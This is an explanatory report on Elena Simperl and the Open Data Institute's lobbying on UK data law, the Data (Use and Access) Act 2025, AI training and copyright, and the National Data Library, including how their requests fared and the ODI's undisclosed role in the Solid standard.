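# Elena Simperl and the Open Data Institute on UK data law, AI copyright and the National Data Library

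## Who is speaking, and what the UK was deciding

Elena Simperl is a professor of computer science at King's College London and director of research at the Open Data Institute (ODI), a UK non-profit that works on how organisations share and govern data. Between 2021 and 2026 the UK government rewrote parts of its data protection law, consulted on whether AI developers may train on copyright works without permission, and adopted a national plan for AI. It also began work on a National Data Library, a project to make public sector data easier to find, link and use. Simperl and the ODI tried to influence these decisions, both jointly and separately.

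Simperl's field is knowledge engineering, which means putting what human experts know into a form that computers can use, such as a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as things and the links between them. After studying in Germany, she moved to the University of Southampton in 2012. According to King's College London's *Meet Professor Elena Simperl*, researchers by then had sophisticated methods for building knowledge bases but too little data to put in them, which led her to study how to persuade organisations to open up their data. She joined King's in 2020 and had also become co-director of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence by March 2026, when the university interviewed her for *Reimagining trust in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026).

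The ODI recorded her appointment as director of research in its annual review for 2023, and the page *Elena Simperl* in The Org, a business directory, gives the month as March. She still held the post in late November 2026, when the ODI's team page listed her as one of four executive leaders. At the ODI she runs a programme on data-centric AI, which is research into the data behind a model rather than the model's design. She also co-chairs the group that develops Croissant, an open standard for describing datasets so that machine-learning software can find and load them, according to King's College London's page *Elena Simperl*.

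### Data policy as AI policy

The ODI made "without data, there is no AI" the theme of its 2023 summit. Simperl and the ODI base most of their requests to government on a more exact version of that slogan, which is that an AI system is only as reliable as the data it can find and interpret. They therefore treat data policy as AI policy.

AI-ready data is data published with the format, description and context that software needs to find it and interpret it correctly. In a blog about a parliamentary debate, *Second reading shows promising signs on Data Use and Access Bill*, the ODI gave the example of a dataset with the entry "T: 32". Someone who knows the source will read this as a temperature, but software needs to be told explicitly that T means temperature and that the unit is Celsius, since 32 degrees is a hot day in Celsius and freezing point in Fahrenheit. A knowledge graph is one way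 to provide that information.

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to exchange data and interpret it in the same way. The ODI compared it to railway gauge in *Data success use and access*, because trains cannot cross between companies' networks if the tracks are different widths. A bank and an energy supplier might both describe their customers carefully but still be unable to combine their records because they use different labels.

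The premise is true but settles little if it means only that developers need data to train a model. There is some evidence for a stronger reading, that the way a public body publishes its data changes the answers people get from AI systems. Simperl and the ODI researcher Neil Majithia reported a test in which AI models gave the correct official statistic in five of 195 queries about figures on data.gov.uk, the government's data portal. This low score shows a real failure, but it isn't enough to determine whether the cause was poor formatting or something else, such as developers' choices about which pages to train on.

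The premise also supports some ODI positions better than others. Much of what the ODI has said about data protection concerns people's rights, which are linked to AI through trust. In its response to the *Data Protection and Digital Information (no. 2) bill* (2023), the ODI argued that when people trust the system less, they and the organisations that serve them share less data, leaving less for any public purpose. The ODI also granted that data is only one part of AI policy. When ministers asked for ideas for their AI plan in 2024, it concentrated on data infrastructure and noted that other respondents might cover other aspects of the technology.

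### The Open Data Institute and Solid

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and the AI researcher Nigel Shadbolt founded the ODI in 2012. The ODI describes itself as a non-profit company limited by guarantee, which means it has voting members and no shareholders to take a profit. Companies House's *OPEN DATA INSTITUTE persons with significant control* shows that Berners-Lee and Shadbolt each hold between a quarter and a half of the voting rights. Louise Burke, the chief executive, has held a share in the same range since April 2026.

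The ODI sells training and consultancy, does research and lobbies on policy. In 2023 it told Parliament that it had taken money from companies, philanthropic bodies, governments and intergovernmental organisations since it was founded. A later profile, the ODI's *The Open Data Institute*, puts commercial income first and grants second. The ODI describes itself as independent of government and non-partisan. It also works closely with government. In 2023 it joined the Smart Data Council and helped to found the government's Smart Data Challenge. Both concern smart data schemes, which let customers have a company share their data with a third party they choose. The ODI has therefore advised Parliament on schemes that it was helping to promote, so it has both practical knowledge of them and a stake in them.

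The ODI's stake in Solid is easier to trace. Solid is an open standard for keeping personal data in stores, called pods, that the individual controls. Apps request access to the pod instead of holding their own copy of the data. Berners-Lee's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the standard with collaborators, and the ODI took over its stewardship in October 2024. Berners-Lee (2024) told the volunteers who maintain Solid that the ODI would serve as their governing body. He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of Inrupt, which welcomed the change (Inrupt, 2024). Inrupt supplies Solid software to large organisations, including the government of Flanders.

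The ODI has recommended Solid to lawmakers without always mentioning that it looks after the technology. In its first response to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, in autumn 2024, the ODI described Solid as a technology it "now stewards". Four months later, in *Written evidence submitted by the Open Data Institute (DUAB09)*, it urged MPs to explore Solid as a possible technical foundation for the Bill but did not mention its own role. Simperl and Majithia also recommended Solid in a January 2025 article without stating the ODI's role. They recommended Croissant too, and the author note gave Simperl's ODI post but not her position in the Croissant group.

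Solid and Croissant are open standards that anyone can use without paying the ODI, so the omissions don't hide a licence fee. But official adoption of a standard would raise its steward's standing and probably increase demand for the steward's advice, so a committee weighing Solid against rival technologies had reason to want the omitted information.

### Signed, quoted and unsigned statements

The public record on these questions comes in forms that carry different weight as evidence of what Simperl thinks.

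The strongest evidence of Simperl's policy views comes from texts that name her as an author. These include *Why the UK must lead on data to unlock AI's full potential*, her Computer Weekly article with Majithia, and *How an AI-ready National Data Library would help UK science* (2025), a technical paper on which she was lead author, with Albert Meroño Peñuela of King's and collaborators at the ODI. Co-authors share the wording, but each has put their name to the whole text.

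Press officers and journalists have also quoted her. When the library paper came out, King's College London's *King's scientists' plans for AI-ready National Data Library could turbocharge economy* (2025) quoted her as saying that "data libraries in this country are fundamentally a pre-AI resource". Someone else selected the remark and wrote the text around it, including the headline's prediction about the economy, so only the quoted words should count as her position.

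The largest group is ODI submissions, briefings and blogs with no named author, including the February 2025 evidence to MPs. How far such a text reflects Simperl's view depends on its subject. Three items under "Content by Elena Simperl" on her ODI profile page, *Elena Simperl*, have the same titles as entries in the ODI's *Consultation responses*. They cover large language models, generative AI in education and an AI-ready National Data Library. None of the titles shown on her profile is a response to a data protection bill.

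Website credits are weak evidence of authorship, but they fit the way the ODI divides its work. Resham Kotecha heads policy, which was formerly part of another director's portfolio, as the profile *Emma Thwaites* on the ODI's site shows. The division is not strict, since Kotecha and Simperl wrote together about AI and the 2024 elections. In its February 2025 evidence, the ODI also asked for the law to require AI-ready data standards and gave knowledge graphs as the example, which looks like the influence of Simperl's research.

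Simperl has argued the ODI's case on AI-ready data and the National Data Library under her own name, so unsigned ODI texts on those subjects are a reasonable guide to her view. Detailed ODI positions on other subjects, such as the independence of the data protection regulator, should be attributed to the ODI alone. As one of its leaders, she shares responsibility for the organisation's direction, but that does not mean she wrote or endorsed each recommendation. Anything the ODI sent to government before 2023, including its response to the 2021 data reform consultation, predates her appointment.

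### How the statements reached government

In a government consultation, a department publishes proposals or questions and anyone may reply by a deadline. Ministers normally publish a response, and they can reject what they have heard. The ODI used a consultation in the summer of 2024 to press for an AI-ready National Data Library. The finished plan included a library, and in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver* the ODI welcomed the "alignment with our work". That wording does not claim credit for the library. The governing Labour Party had already promised one in its election manifesto, so its inclusion in the plan is not evidence of the ODI's influence.

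Written evidence to a bill committee comes later, once a proposed law is before Parliament. A small group of MPs goes through the bill clause by clause, and outside organisations can send them comments, which Parliament publishes. The ODI's evidence of February 2025 set out changes to the Bill and supplied questions for MPs to put to ministers, such as how the government would define a "reasonable and proportionate" search when a person asks an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Such questions can lead a minister to answer in writing. After the Commons debate of 12 February 2025, the minister Chris Bryant sent the MP Chi Onwurah a letter about open standards and data sharing, *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025).

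A briefing to peers, the members of the House of Lords, is a short private or public note that tells them which amendments an organisation supports. For the Lords committee stage of an earlier data bill in 2024, the ODI named the peers whose amendments it backed and the clauses those amendments would change. Organisations compete hard for peers' attention. *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, an account by the campaign group Connected by Data of an earlier debate on the same bill, notes how many briefings peers had received.

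Signed articles, blogs and press quotations have no formal place in the process. They reach officials, journalists and other campaigners, and an organisation can use them to respond to an announcement within days.

The ODI's blog on the Lords debate of 19 November 2024 illustrates how hard it is to measure the effect of the ODI's advocacy. The ODI wrote that Lord Knight of Weymouth had echoed its call for common data standards across industries, and that Viscount Colville had agreed with it on international standards. But several groups were making similar points, and the ODI reported only one peer, Baroness Kidron, mentioning it by name. It also wrote that nobody in the debate called specifically for AI-ready data, the request closest to Simperl's research.

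### The decisions, 2021 to 2026

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September to November 2021 | The government consulted on reforming the data protection law that the UK had kept after leaving the European Union. |
| July 2022 | Ministers introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. They replaced it with a second version in March 2023. |
| May 2024 | The Bill fell when Parliament closed for the general election, which Labour won in July. |
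| October 2024 | The new government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the House of Lords. |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | The government consulted on copyright and AI. |
| January 2025 | The government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. |
| 19 June 2025 | The Data (Use and Access) Bill received Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and became an Act. |
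| March 2026 | The government published a report on copyright and AI, as the Act required. |

The data bills were closely related. Lord Holmes of Richmond called them "one Bill with three different names" in the November 2024 debate (Holmes's speech on the *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The ODI could often reuse its criticism of one version for the next, which helps to explain why its requests changed so little after a change of government.

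The decisions also came close together. In the first two months of 2025, the Action Plan appeared, the copyright consultation closed, and the Data (Use and Access) Bill moved from the Lords to the Commons. Simperl's two signed texts on the National Data Library and public data date from the same weeks, as does the ODI's evidence to MPs.

By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. The ODI reported in its newsletter *The truth is out there* that he had used a first speech to the United Nations to call for a single set of global principles and standards on AI. The change of prime minister matters less for the Data (Use and Access) Act, which remains law unless Parliament amends it, than for the Action Plan, which is not law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reported in its accounts for 2025 to 2026 that the plan had moved into delivery,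 but it still depends on ministers continuing to support and fund it.

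## Data protection reform and the Data (Use and Access) Act

The ODI agreed with successive governments that data law needed reform, but it wanted different changes. In 2023 and early 2024 it mostly defended protections that ministers proposed to remove. After the change of government it concentrated on technical measures, such as common data standards and automatic privacy settings. The ODI's website lists nothing on the Act under Simperl's name. Only one of these requests, for AI-ready standards, matches articles she has signed.

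### Protections the ODI defended

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. It requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it begins a risky use of personal data, setting out what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will reduce the risk. The second Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have removed this duty, and in May 2023 the ODI asked Parliament to keep it. The ODI argued that an assessment makes an organisation look for problems while it can still change the project. Earlier that year, in *Data protection reform and the future of data policy* (2023), it had also called for organisations to publish their assessments where possible.

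The Bill would also have let organisations refuse a "vexatious or excessive" subject access request, a person's legal request to see the personal data an organisation holds about them. The ODI cited a calculation by Connected by Data, based on government figures, that the reform would save small and medium-sized firms about £59 a year. If that is an average, the few firms that receive very large requests could face heavy costs, but the saving is still a weak reason to limit everyone's right of access. The ODI also said that firms with orderly records can answer requests cheaply and need the same records to share data with other businesses.

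One case in the ODI's response involved both safeguards. Until 2019 the public did not know that the Department for Education kept data on religion from university applications on named records. The campaign group Defend Digital Me revealed this through a subject access request, and the department's impact assessment for its pupil database later became public for the first time.

The ODI objected that the Bill would relax human oversight of automated decisions and leave it to the people harmed to complain. A job applicant rejected by software sees only her own result, so she may be unable to detect a bias that shows up only across thousands of decisions. The ODI therefore also wanted compulsory reporting of algorithm use. Most respondents to a government consultation had supported the idea, but ministers left it out of the Bill.

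The ODI also opposed letting ministers set strategic priorities for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO has to hold the government to account for its own use of data, so the ODI wanted it to answer to Parliament.

In its briefing to peers, *DPDI Bill, Lords Committee Stage* (2024), the ODI backed amendments to make public authorities publish their impact assessments, to extend the rules on automated decisions to partly automated ones, and to let organisations bring data protection complaints themselves. It also opposed late additions to the bill on the powers of the Department for Work and Pensions.

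That Bill fell at the election, and Labour's replacement left out several of the disputed provisions. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, these included plans to remove impact assessments and processing records, create an exemption for vexatious requests, and replace data protection officers. Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, used its *Briefing* on the new Bill to welcome the end of plans for ministers to dictate the regulator's priorities. The ODI also welcomed the regulator's continued independence in its first reaction. Much of what the ODI had sought to protect was kept, but other groups had opposed the same clauses and a new party was in power, so the result is weak evidence of the ODI's own influence.

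The new Bill otherwise stayed close to the old one, as the law firm Clifford Chance noted in *UK data reform resurrected* (2024). Lord Clement-Jones said in a speech that the clause on automated decisions was also close to the old version (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Clement-Jones contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*). Human oversight, one of the ODI's main concerns in 2023, therefore remained in dispute.

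### The requests of February 2025

The ODI's *Written Evidence to the Public Bill Committee* dealt mostly with new systems for sharing and controlling data. Its first request was for a central authority to develop standards for smart data schemes in every sector. In an earlier blog, the ODI had stressed details that most industries record, such as a customer's name and address.

The ODI wanted other sectors to have independent bodies like those that run open banking, funded at first by public money and later by industry. It credited open banking with more than 4,800 skilled jobs in 2022 to 2023. In the Lords, however, Lord Vaux said that open banking had taken off more slowly than hoped and called for a review of the reasons. A central authority could also delay a scheme that is ready to start if it must first settle standards for sectors that are not ready. The ODI's case is strongest for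 the details that all sectors share and weaker for specialised data such as electricity readings.

The ODI also wanted the law to require AI-ready standards such as enterprise knowledge graphs (knowledge graphs of an organisation's own data). It had earlier pointed to Google's use of the technique to improve its AI model's answers. That supports the method, but a law that names a method could still require it after it stops being useful. A duty to publish the meaning and units of each field would serve the same purpose and leave the choice of technology open.

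The ODI also wanted smart data schemes to let customers download their own records or move them into a store they control, as well as send them to a third party such as a budgeting app. It asked for a link to digital identity too. The government's draft rules for identity services already included a "holder", an app in which people keep verified details, and the ODI wanted people to be able to add their smart data to it.

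#### Privacy signals

The ODI wanted to replace most cookie pop-ups with privacy signals, which are preferences that a person's software sends to websites automatically. Suppose Maya is happy for a newspaper's website to count her visit but does not want advertisers to profile her. At present she has to answer a pop-up on the newspaper's site and another on the next site she visits. Under the ODI's plan, she would record both preferences once in her browser, and the newspaper would describe its uses of data in a standard form that software can read. When she opened the site, her browser would send her preferences, and the site would count her visit without loading advertising trackers or showing a pop-up. If she later wanted personalised offers from the newspaper, she could change the setting for that site alone.

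Websites that earn money from tracking have a reason to ignore privacy signals, so the ODI wanted a legal framework. In November 2024 it proposed, as a first step, requiring sites to obey two existing signals, Global Privacy Control and Advanced Data Protection Control. It had no full answer on enforcement, since the questions it suggested MPs ask ministers included how to make organisations respect the signals. Browser makers, some of which sell advertising, would also gain influence because they would design the settings and choose the defaults. A general refusal is easy to apply to sites a user has never visited, but a general acceptance is harder to justify because the user cannot know what they are agreeing to.

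The previous government's Bill had included a provision on consent through browsers. Labour's Bill omitted it, and the ODI noted that no peer raised the subject at second reading.

#### Access requests, identity and genomic data

The new Bill required organisations to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search when answering a subject access request. The ODI wanted official guidance or regulations to define the phrase, so that organisations could not use it to avoid giving a meaningful answer. Open Rights Group explained that an organisation with badly kept records could claim that a full search would be disproportionate, because finding a person's data would take more effort. An AI developer could make the same claim about a system that is hard to search.

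The ODI's other proposal on access requests, open standards for application programming interfaces (APIs), would have reduced this incentive. APIs let one program request data from another. With open standards, a person's software could send the same request to a bank and a supermarket and read both answers. Companies would have to build systems that could find the data, which would cost money at first but make it less convincing for them to claim that requests were too difficult to answer.

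On digital identity, the ODI wanted the law to require alignment with international standards and consultation with the bodies that write them. A UK digital credential is useless for proving age or address to a company abroad if that company's software cannot read it. Viscount Colville, who supported naming a standards body in the Bill, said ministers preferred to keep their flexibility over the rules.

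The ODI also asked for "robust safeguards" for genomic data (information from a person's DNA) and other sensitive data, but it did not say what the safeguards should be. UK law already gave genetic data special protection.

### How the requests fared

The table compares the ODI's main requests from 2023 and 2025 with the final law. The smart data entries follow the text of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025).

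| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep impact assessments and reject the "vexatious" ground for refusing access requests | Adopted, because the new government dropped both changes |
| Keep human oversight of automated decisions | Partly adopted: people can obtain human intervention afterwards |
| Require reports on algorithm use | Absent |
| One authority for smart data standards | Absent: regulations can provide for separate standards bodies |
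| AI-ready data standards | Left to regulations, with no duty to make standards AI-ready |
| Let customers obtain their own data | Left to regulations, under an express power |
| Privacy signals | Absent: the Act exempts some low-risk cookies from consent instead |
| Define a "reasonable and proportionate" search | Absent: left to courts and the regulator's guidance |
| Open APIs for access requests | Absent |
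| Align digital identity with international standards | Left to the government's framework rules |
| New safeguards for genomic data | Absent: existing protection remains |
| Use of Solid | Absent |

Section 2 of the Act lets ministers require a company to give data "to the customer, at the customer's request", which is close to the ODI's wording, but it creates no right for customers until ministers make regulations for a particular sector. The bodies in section 7 that would set standards for exchanging data also depend on such regulations. Lord Vaux complained in the November 2024 debate that the Bill consisted mainly of powers to regulate, and this is true of the final Act's provisions on smart data.

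These powers took effect at Royal Assent in June 2025, according to the government's commencement plan, *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Most of the digital identity rules followed on 1 December 2025. Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* notes that this stage excluded the sections on public authorities sharing information with identity services. The main data protection changes came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

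### Was the Act a step forward?

When the Bill passed Parliament, after a long dispute in the Lords over AI and copyright, the Open Data Institute (2025) called it a "significant and positive step forward" and added that the real test would be implementation. In *Dangerous Data Bill Affects Us All, Not Just Creative Industries*, Open Rights Group described the law as a transfer of power from the public to the powerful. The ODI was mainly praising the provisions on smart data and digital identity, while Open Rights Group was criticising the changes to data protection.

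The sharpest difference concerned automated decisions. The old rules prohibited organisations from making significant decisions about people by software alone, with some exceptions. The Act limits this prohibition, still with exceptions, to decisions that use special category data, such as health or genetic data. Other automated decisions are lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists these as information about the decision, a chance to challenge it and access to human intervention. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) describes the new approach as permission with safeguards.

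Open Rights Group went too far in saying that people no longer have a right to opt out, since the prohibition survives for special category data, but its underlying complaint is sound. If software turns someone down for a loan, they can ask for a human review, but only after the decision, and some people will not know how or have the time. The ODI raised this objection itself in 2023, yet it made no request on automated decisions in its February 2025 evidence and did not mention the change in its June verdict. Its favourable assessment is therefore incomplete by its own standard.

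Open Rights Group also objected to ministers' new powers to change data protection rules through regulations, which Parliament rarely blocks. It wrote that the Commons had last opposed such a measure in 1979. The ODI was relying on similar powers for smart data, where regulations could give customers new rights. One can consistently support one power and oppose the other, but both leave the public dependent on future ministers' decisions.

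### Data transfers and EU adequacy

Under EU law, companies can send personal data freely to a country whose data protection the European Commission has judged "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The UK received this judgement, called an adequacy decision, in 2021. Without it, a French company sending customer records to a UK supplier would normally need special contract terms. In 2023 the ODI cited the government's estimate that losing adequacy would lead to £190 million to £460 million in one-off contract costs, plus £210 million to £420 million a year in lost exports. Open Rights Group put the legal and compliance costs at £1 billion to £1.6 billion.

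The Act put adequacy in question partly because it changed the UK's test for sending data abroad. A minister may now approve transfers to a country if its standard of protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's. The concern in Brussels was onward transfer, in which data goes from the EU to the UK and then to a country with weaker protection. The ODI called the new test a "subtle lowering of the bar" and said high standards were essential to public trust and international business. It did not predict that the UK would lose adequacy, and it noted that EU authorities had not raised the alarm.

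In *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, found that the UK's new list of factors no longer mentioned public authorities' access to data or the independence of the regulator in the receiving country. Under the new list, a minister considers whether a country has an enforcement authority and what powers that authority has. The Board also noted that EU law has no general "reasonable and proportionate" limit on searches. Like the ODI, it wanted a clear definition, and it asked for the definition to be narrow.

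The Commission renewed adequacy on 19 December 2025. The renewal lasts until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to its press release, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (2025). In *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2574* (2025), the Commission reasoned that the UK's list was not exhaustive and that it kept the core of the old one. UK authorities had also confirmed that ministers would consider foreign governments' access to data. So far the UK had approved transfers under its own rules only to South Korea and to certified US companies, which the EU had also approved.

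The Commission accepted that the Act's provision on searches put existing case law into statute. Courts already weighed the likely benefit of the information to the person against the effort of finding it. The change is therefore smaller than Open Rights Group suggested, although organisations that keep poor records still have an advantage.

The renewal disproved the more urgent warnings that the UK would lose its adequacy status because of the Act. But it did not show that the new test is as strict as the old one, because the Commission relied partly on assurances about how ministers would apply it. The question would reopen if a minister approved a country that the EU considered unsafe. Open Rights Group had also warned of a challenge at the EU's Court of Justice, which can annul an adequacy decision. The ODI's position, that the risk was real and depended on how far the UK diverged, has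 held up better than the prediction of imminent loss.

### Does recommending Solid weaken the ODI's case?

The ODI recommended Solid to MPs without disclosing its own role, listing benefits such as personal control and secure sharing. It gave no costs, no comparison with rival technologies and no results from existing users, so its case would have been weak even if it had no interest in the outcome.

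The ODI also has an interest in some of its other requests. If customers can take their records from banks and energy companies, they need somewhere to keep them, and a Solid pod is one option. A law that gave people this right would probably increase demand for Solid even if it didn't mention the standard.

The ODI was asking for easier access to personal data more than a year before it took over Solid. In early 2023, it argued in *Data protection reform and the future of data policy* that people should have continuous access to data about themselves instead of having to make one-off requests. The timing makes it unlikely that the ODI invented this proposal to promote Solid, though its co-founder Berners-Lee was already developing Solid and could have influenced the proposal.

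Most of the other proposals do not depend on Solid. A company can obey a privacy signal, or answer an access request through an open API, whatever technology the person uses to store their data. The undisclosed interest is a good reason to discount the ODI's advice on which personal data store to adopt, but not to dismiss its advice on standards or access rights. MPs could have tested the recommendation by asking what Solid would add to the holder apps already included in the government's digital identity rules.

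## Copyright and the training of AI models

To train a generative AI model, a developer copies a huge collection of texts, images or recordings, many of them under copyright, onto its computers. Software then adjusts the model until it captures statistical patterns in these works. Copyright does not protect the facts in a work, but it lets the owner control copying. The legal dispute therefore concerns the copies that the developer makes for training.

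UK law has a text and data mining exception, which lets people copy protected works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. It covers only non-commercial purposes and works that the user can already access lawfully (DLA Piper, 2026). A university researcher can run software over articles in journals her library subscribes to, but a company that copies the same articles in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence. Developers can avoid this rule by training elsewhere. They often choose the countries with the most flexible copyright laws, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

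From 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, the government consulted on four options.

| Option | What it would mean for commercial training |
|---|---|
| 0. Do nothing | The law stays as it is |
| 1. Strengthen copyright | Developers need a licence in all cases |
| 2. Broad exception | Developers can copy works without permission |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Developers can copy works unless the owner has said no, and must be more open about what they use |

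Ministers initially preferred option 3, which resembles the EU's rules. It would have moved the burden from the developer to the copyright owner. Companies could have trained on a photographer's pictures unless she objected in a form that their software recognised. She would also have had to deal with copies of her pictures on other people's websites.

### The ODI's position before the consultation

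In January 2022, before Simperl joined, the ODI responded to an earlier consultation on AI and intellectual property. It called the proposals a "missed opportunity" because they focused on making data available and neglected its quality and governance (Open Data Institute, 2022). On text and data mining, it argued that stronger data institutions (organisations that look after data for others) could offer a wider range of datasets and so reduce the risk of bias. It also wanted help for less advanced sectors to benefit from "any relaxation of the law", a phrase that leaves open whether Parliament should relax it.

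A House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots, accepted written submissions until 5 September 2023. The Open Data Institute (ODI) summarised its response in *Large language models*, where it asked for transparency about data and models, with information tailored to different audiences. The summary and its key recommendations do not mention copyright. The response is one of three that the ODI's website lists under Simperl's name.

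The ODI set out its fullest position in an unsigned article, *Update our intellectual property regime to ensure AI models are trained fairly*, published shortly before the 2024 election. By then the government had planned a copyright exception for any purpose, abandoned it, and failed to get publishers and AI developers to agree on a voluntary code. The ODI advised the next government to avoid a single rule for all kinds of work, support collective bargaining and align UK law with other countries' rules.

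The ODI opposed a single rule, arguing that leaving a pop song out of a dataset matters less than leaving out an important scientific paper. It wanted ministers to clarify the scope of the existing exceptions and protect open access to research. Treating songs and papers differently is sensible for specialised systems, such as a model trained to search medical papers. It is harder for a general-purpose model, because the developer would have to sort billions of songs, papers and web pages into legal categories before training.

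Collective bargaining would build on the UK's collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many owners and share out the fees. An organisation representing thousands of illustrators has more power to negotiate with a large AI company than a single illustrator does. The ODI wanted government to give these bodies an explicit role in negotiating with AI developers. People who publish online without belonging to one, such as bloggers and forum users, would need some other representation.

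The recommendation on alignment gives ministers less guidance, because the countries the ODI described had chosen different rules. Singapore had made it easy to train AI on copyrighted work, while the EU let copyright owners opt out of commercial use. A government could follow either approach and say it was aligning with another jurisdiction.

The ODI also quoted critics of the main alternatives. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had called opt-outs "an ineffective governance mechanism", and Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, had warned that a system based on expensive licences would concentrate power in large companies. The ODI agreed that opt-out tools could not solve the problem alone, but it supported new ways for owners to signal their preferences and a common standard for those signals. These views could fit either a version of option 3 with strong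 collective bargaining or a licensing system with exceptions for research.

In July 2024 the ODI made five requests to the new Labour government, including an updated intellectual property regime and more transparency about the data used to train high-risk models. According to MadTech Mag's *Fundamental issues including shortage of high quality data threaten the AI boom* (2024), the aim was for training to "prioritise trust and empowerment of stakeholders". The ODI did not say whether developers should need permission to train models on copyrighted work.

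### No published response to the four options

In July 2026, the ODI's list of consultation responses had no entry for the copyright consultation of 2024 to 2025. Its February 2025 evidence to MPs on the Data (Use and Access) Bill does not mention copyright either. Neither omission is evidence that the ODI supported or opposed any of the options.

Other organisations with an interest in open data did choose an option. Paul Keller of the Open Future Foundation answered "Yes" when the government asked whether option 3 was most likely to meet its objectives. In his *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called the EU's approach a "sensible balance". The ODI had recommended in 2024 that government engage with an Open Future project on AI and shared knowledge, but that does not mean it agreed with Keller about the opt-out.

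### The dispute over disclosure

While the consultation was open, the crossbench peer Baroness Kidron persuaded the Lords to add copyright clauses to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Kidron explained in her evidence to MPs, *Submission to the Data (Use and Access) Bill*, that the clauses would keep the existing requirement for a licence and make it enforceable. Companies that marketed a general-purpose AI model in the UK would have to follow UK copyright law, even if they had trained it abroad. They would have to identify the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) they used and give copyright owners enough detail to find individual works. The Information Commissioner's Office could fine companies that broke the rules, and owners could take them to court.

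One industry objection was that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Kidron replied that each owner would learn only whether a developer had used their own work, and that a model's commercial value lay in how the developer selected and weighted the data. This answers much of the objection, but owners who pooled their results could still reconstruct part of a developer's list of sources.

Kidron also argued that companies with licences would find disclosure easy because they already had the records. However, records may be missing for older models. A Washington Post investigation cited by the Open Data Institute concluded that many companies did not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material in it.

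The government said the issue was too complex to settle through late amendments to this Bill, since it was still working on the consultation and planned separate AI legislation. The Lords and Commons sent the Bill back and forth until peers accepted a compromise in June 2025. The disclosure duty was dropped, and the government promised a report on copyright and AI that would also cover models trained abroad. The final Act gave ministers nine months to publish the report (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*).

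That month, the Open Data Institute described the dispute as a "balancing act" between protecting creative rights and avoiding hasty regulation of AI. It reported both sides' arguments without choosing an option. The institute also called it ironic that a debate "not about data or privacy" had dominated the Bill's last stages. That is a strange description of a dispute about training data, particularly from an organisation that had asked for mandatory reporting of such data a year earlier.

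In 2024 the ODI asked for developers to report their training data in a standard form so that regulators and others could compare models, whereas Kidron wanted copyright owners to be able to find individual works. An organisation could consistently support the first and doubt the second, but the ODI did not say in June 2025 whether this was its view.

### What Simperl's research implies for disclosure rules

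Simperl has published research on the problem that Kidron's clauses addressed. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith et al., 2024), which she wrote with four co-authors, examined what developers had disclosed about the data behind AI systems that had caused public concern. It found low transparency across a wide range of these systems.

The ODI then developed an index to rate how well developers document their data. In the first version, the ODI rated five of the 22 models as high, six as medium and eleven as low. Simperl presented the results at a webinar with ODI researchers Ben Snaith and Sophia Worth. These findings support a legal duty to disclose data, because disclosure had been voluntary and developers had provided little or poor information about half of the models.

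The research also bears on what such a duty should require. At a workshop on the index, the Open Data Institute found that basic statistics, such as the size of a dataset, were useful but not enough to achieve transparency. A photographer who learns that a model's training set contains five billion images still does not know whether hers are among them. She needs a way to search for her work, while a regulator checking for bias needs to know which groups of people the images show. A single public summary would probably not serve either of them well.

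A high score on the index does not guarantee that copyright owners can find their works in a developer's training data. The ODI gave high ratings for detailed and accessible documentation, consistent use of transparency tools and clear explanations of development decisions, and a developer could do all of this without letting a photographer search its data.

Developers first train a model on a large general collection of data and later fine-tune it on a smaller one chosen for a particular purpose. In its 2024 recommendations, the ODI noted that when developers publish anything about this data, they tend to describe the smaller collection, although the larger one is more likely to contain copyrighted material. A useful disclosure rule would therefore have to cover both. The ODI also recommended that the government support Croissant, the dataset standard, and this time stated that it co-chaired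 the group developing it.

*Copyright and AI training data*, a journal article on the EU's disclosure rules, argues that transparency alone cannot resolve how the law should respond to AI training. Even if complete disclosure let a photographer find her pictures in a dataset, the law would still have to determine whether the developer needed her permission and what it owed her.

### A levy on AI-generated content

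In a January 2025 Computer Weekly article, mainly about how government publishes data for AI, Simperl and Majithia briefly raised the possibility of "a levy on AI-generated content to fund trusted information sources". They listed it with tax incentives for companies and open-data requirements for publicly funded projects as ways to encourage responsible data sharing. The levy is the closest Simperl has come to a copyright proposal under her own name.

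A levy, unlike a licence, does not involve permission. A newspaper can refuse to license its archive to an AI company, or it can negotiate a price and receive the payment. Under a levy, someone would pay for having produced content with AI, whether or not the model had learned from that newspaper. The money would go to a fund for trusted sources, which might give a grant to a public body that gives its data away and nothing to a novelist whose books a developer had used.

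This would suit an information system that depends on free public sources, since those sources have nothing to sell under a licensing deal. A levy on content sold in the UK could also apply regardless of where the developer trained the model. But a company that paid for all its training data would owe as much as one that paid for none, unless the rules made an exception.

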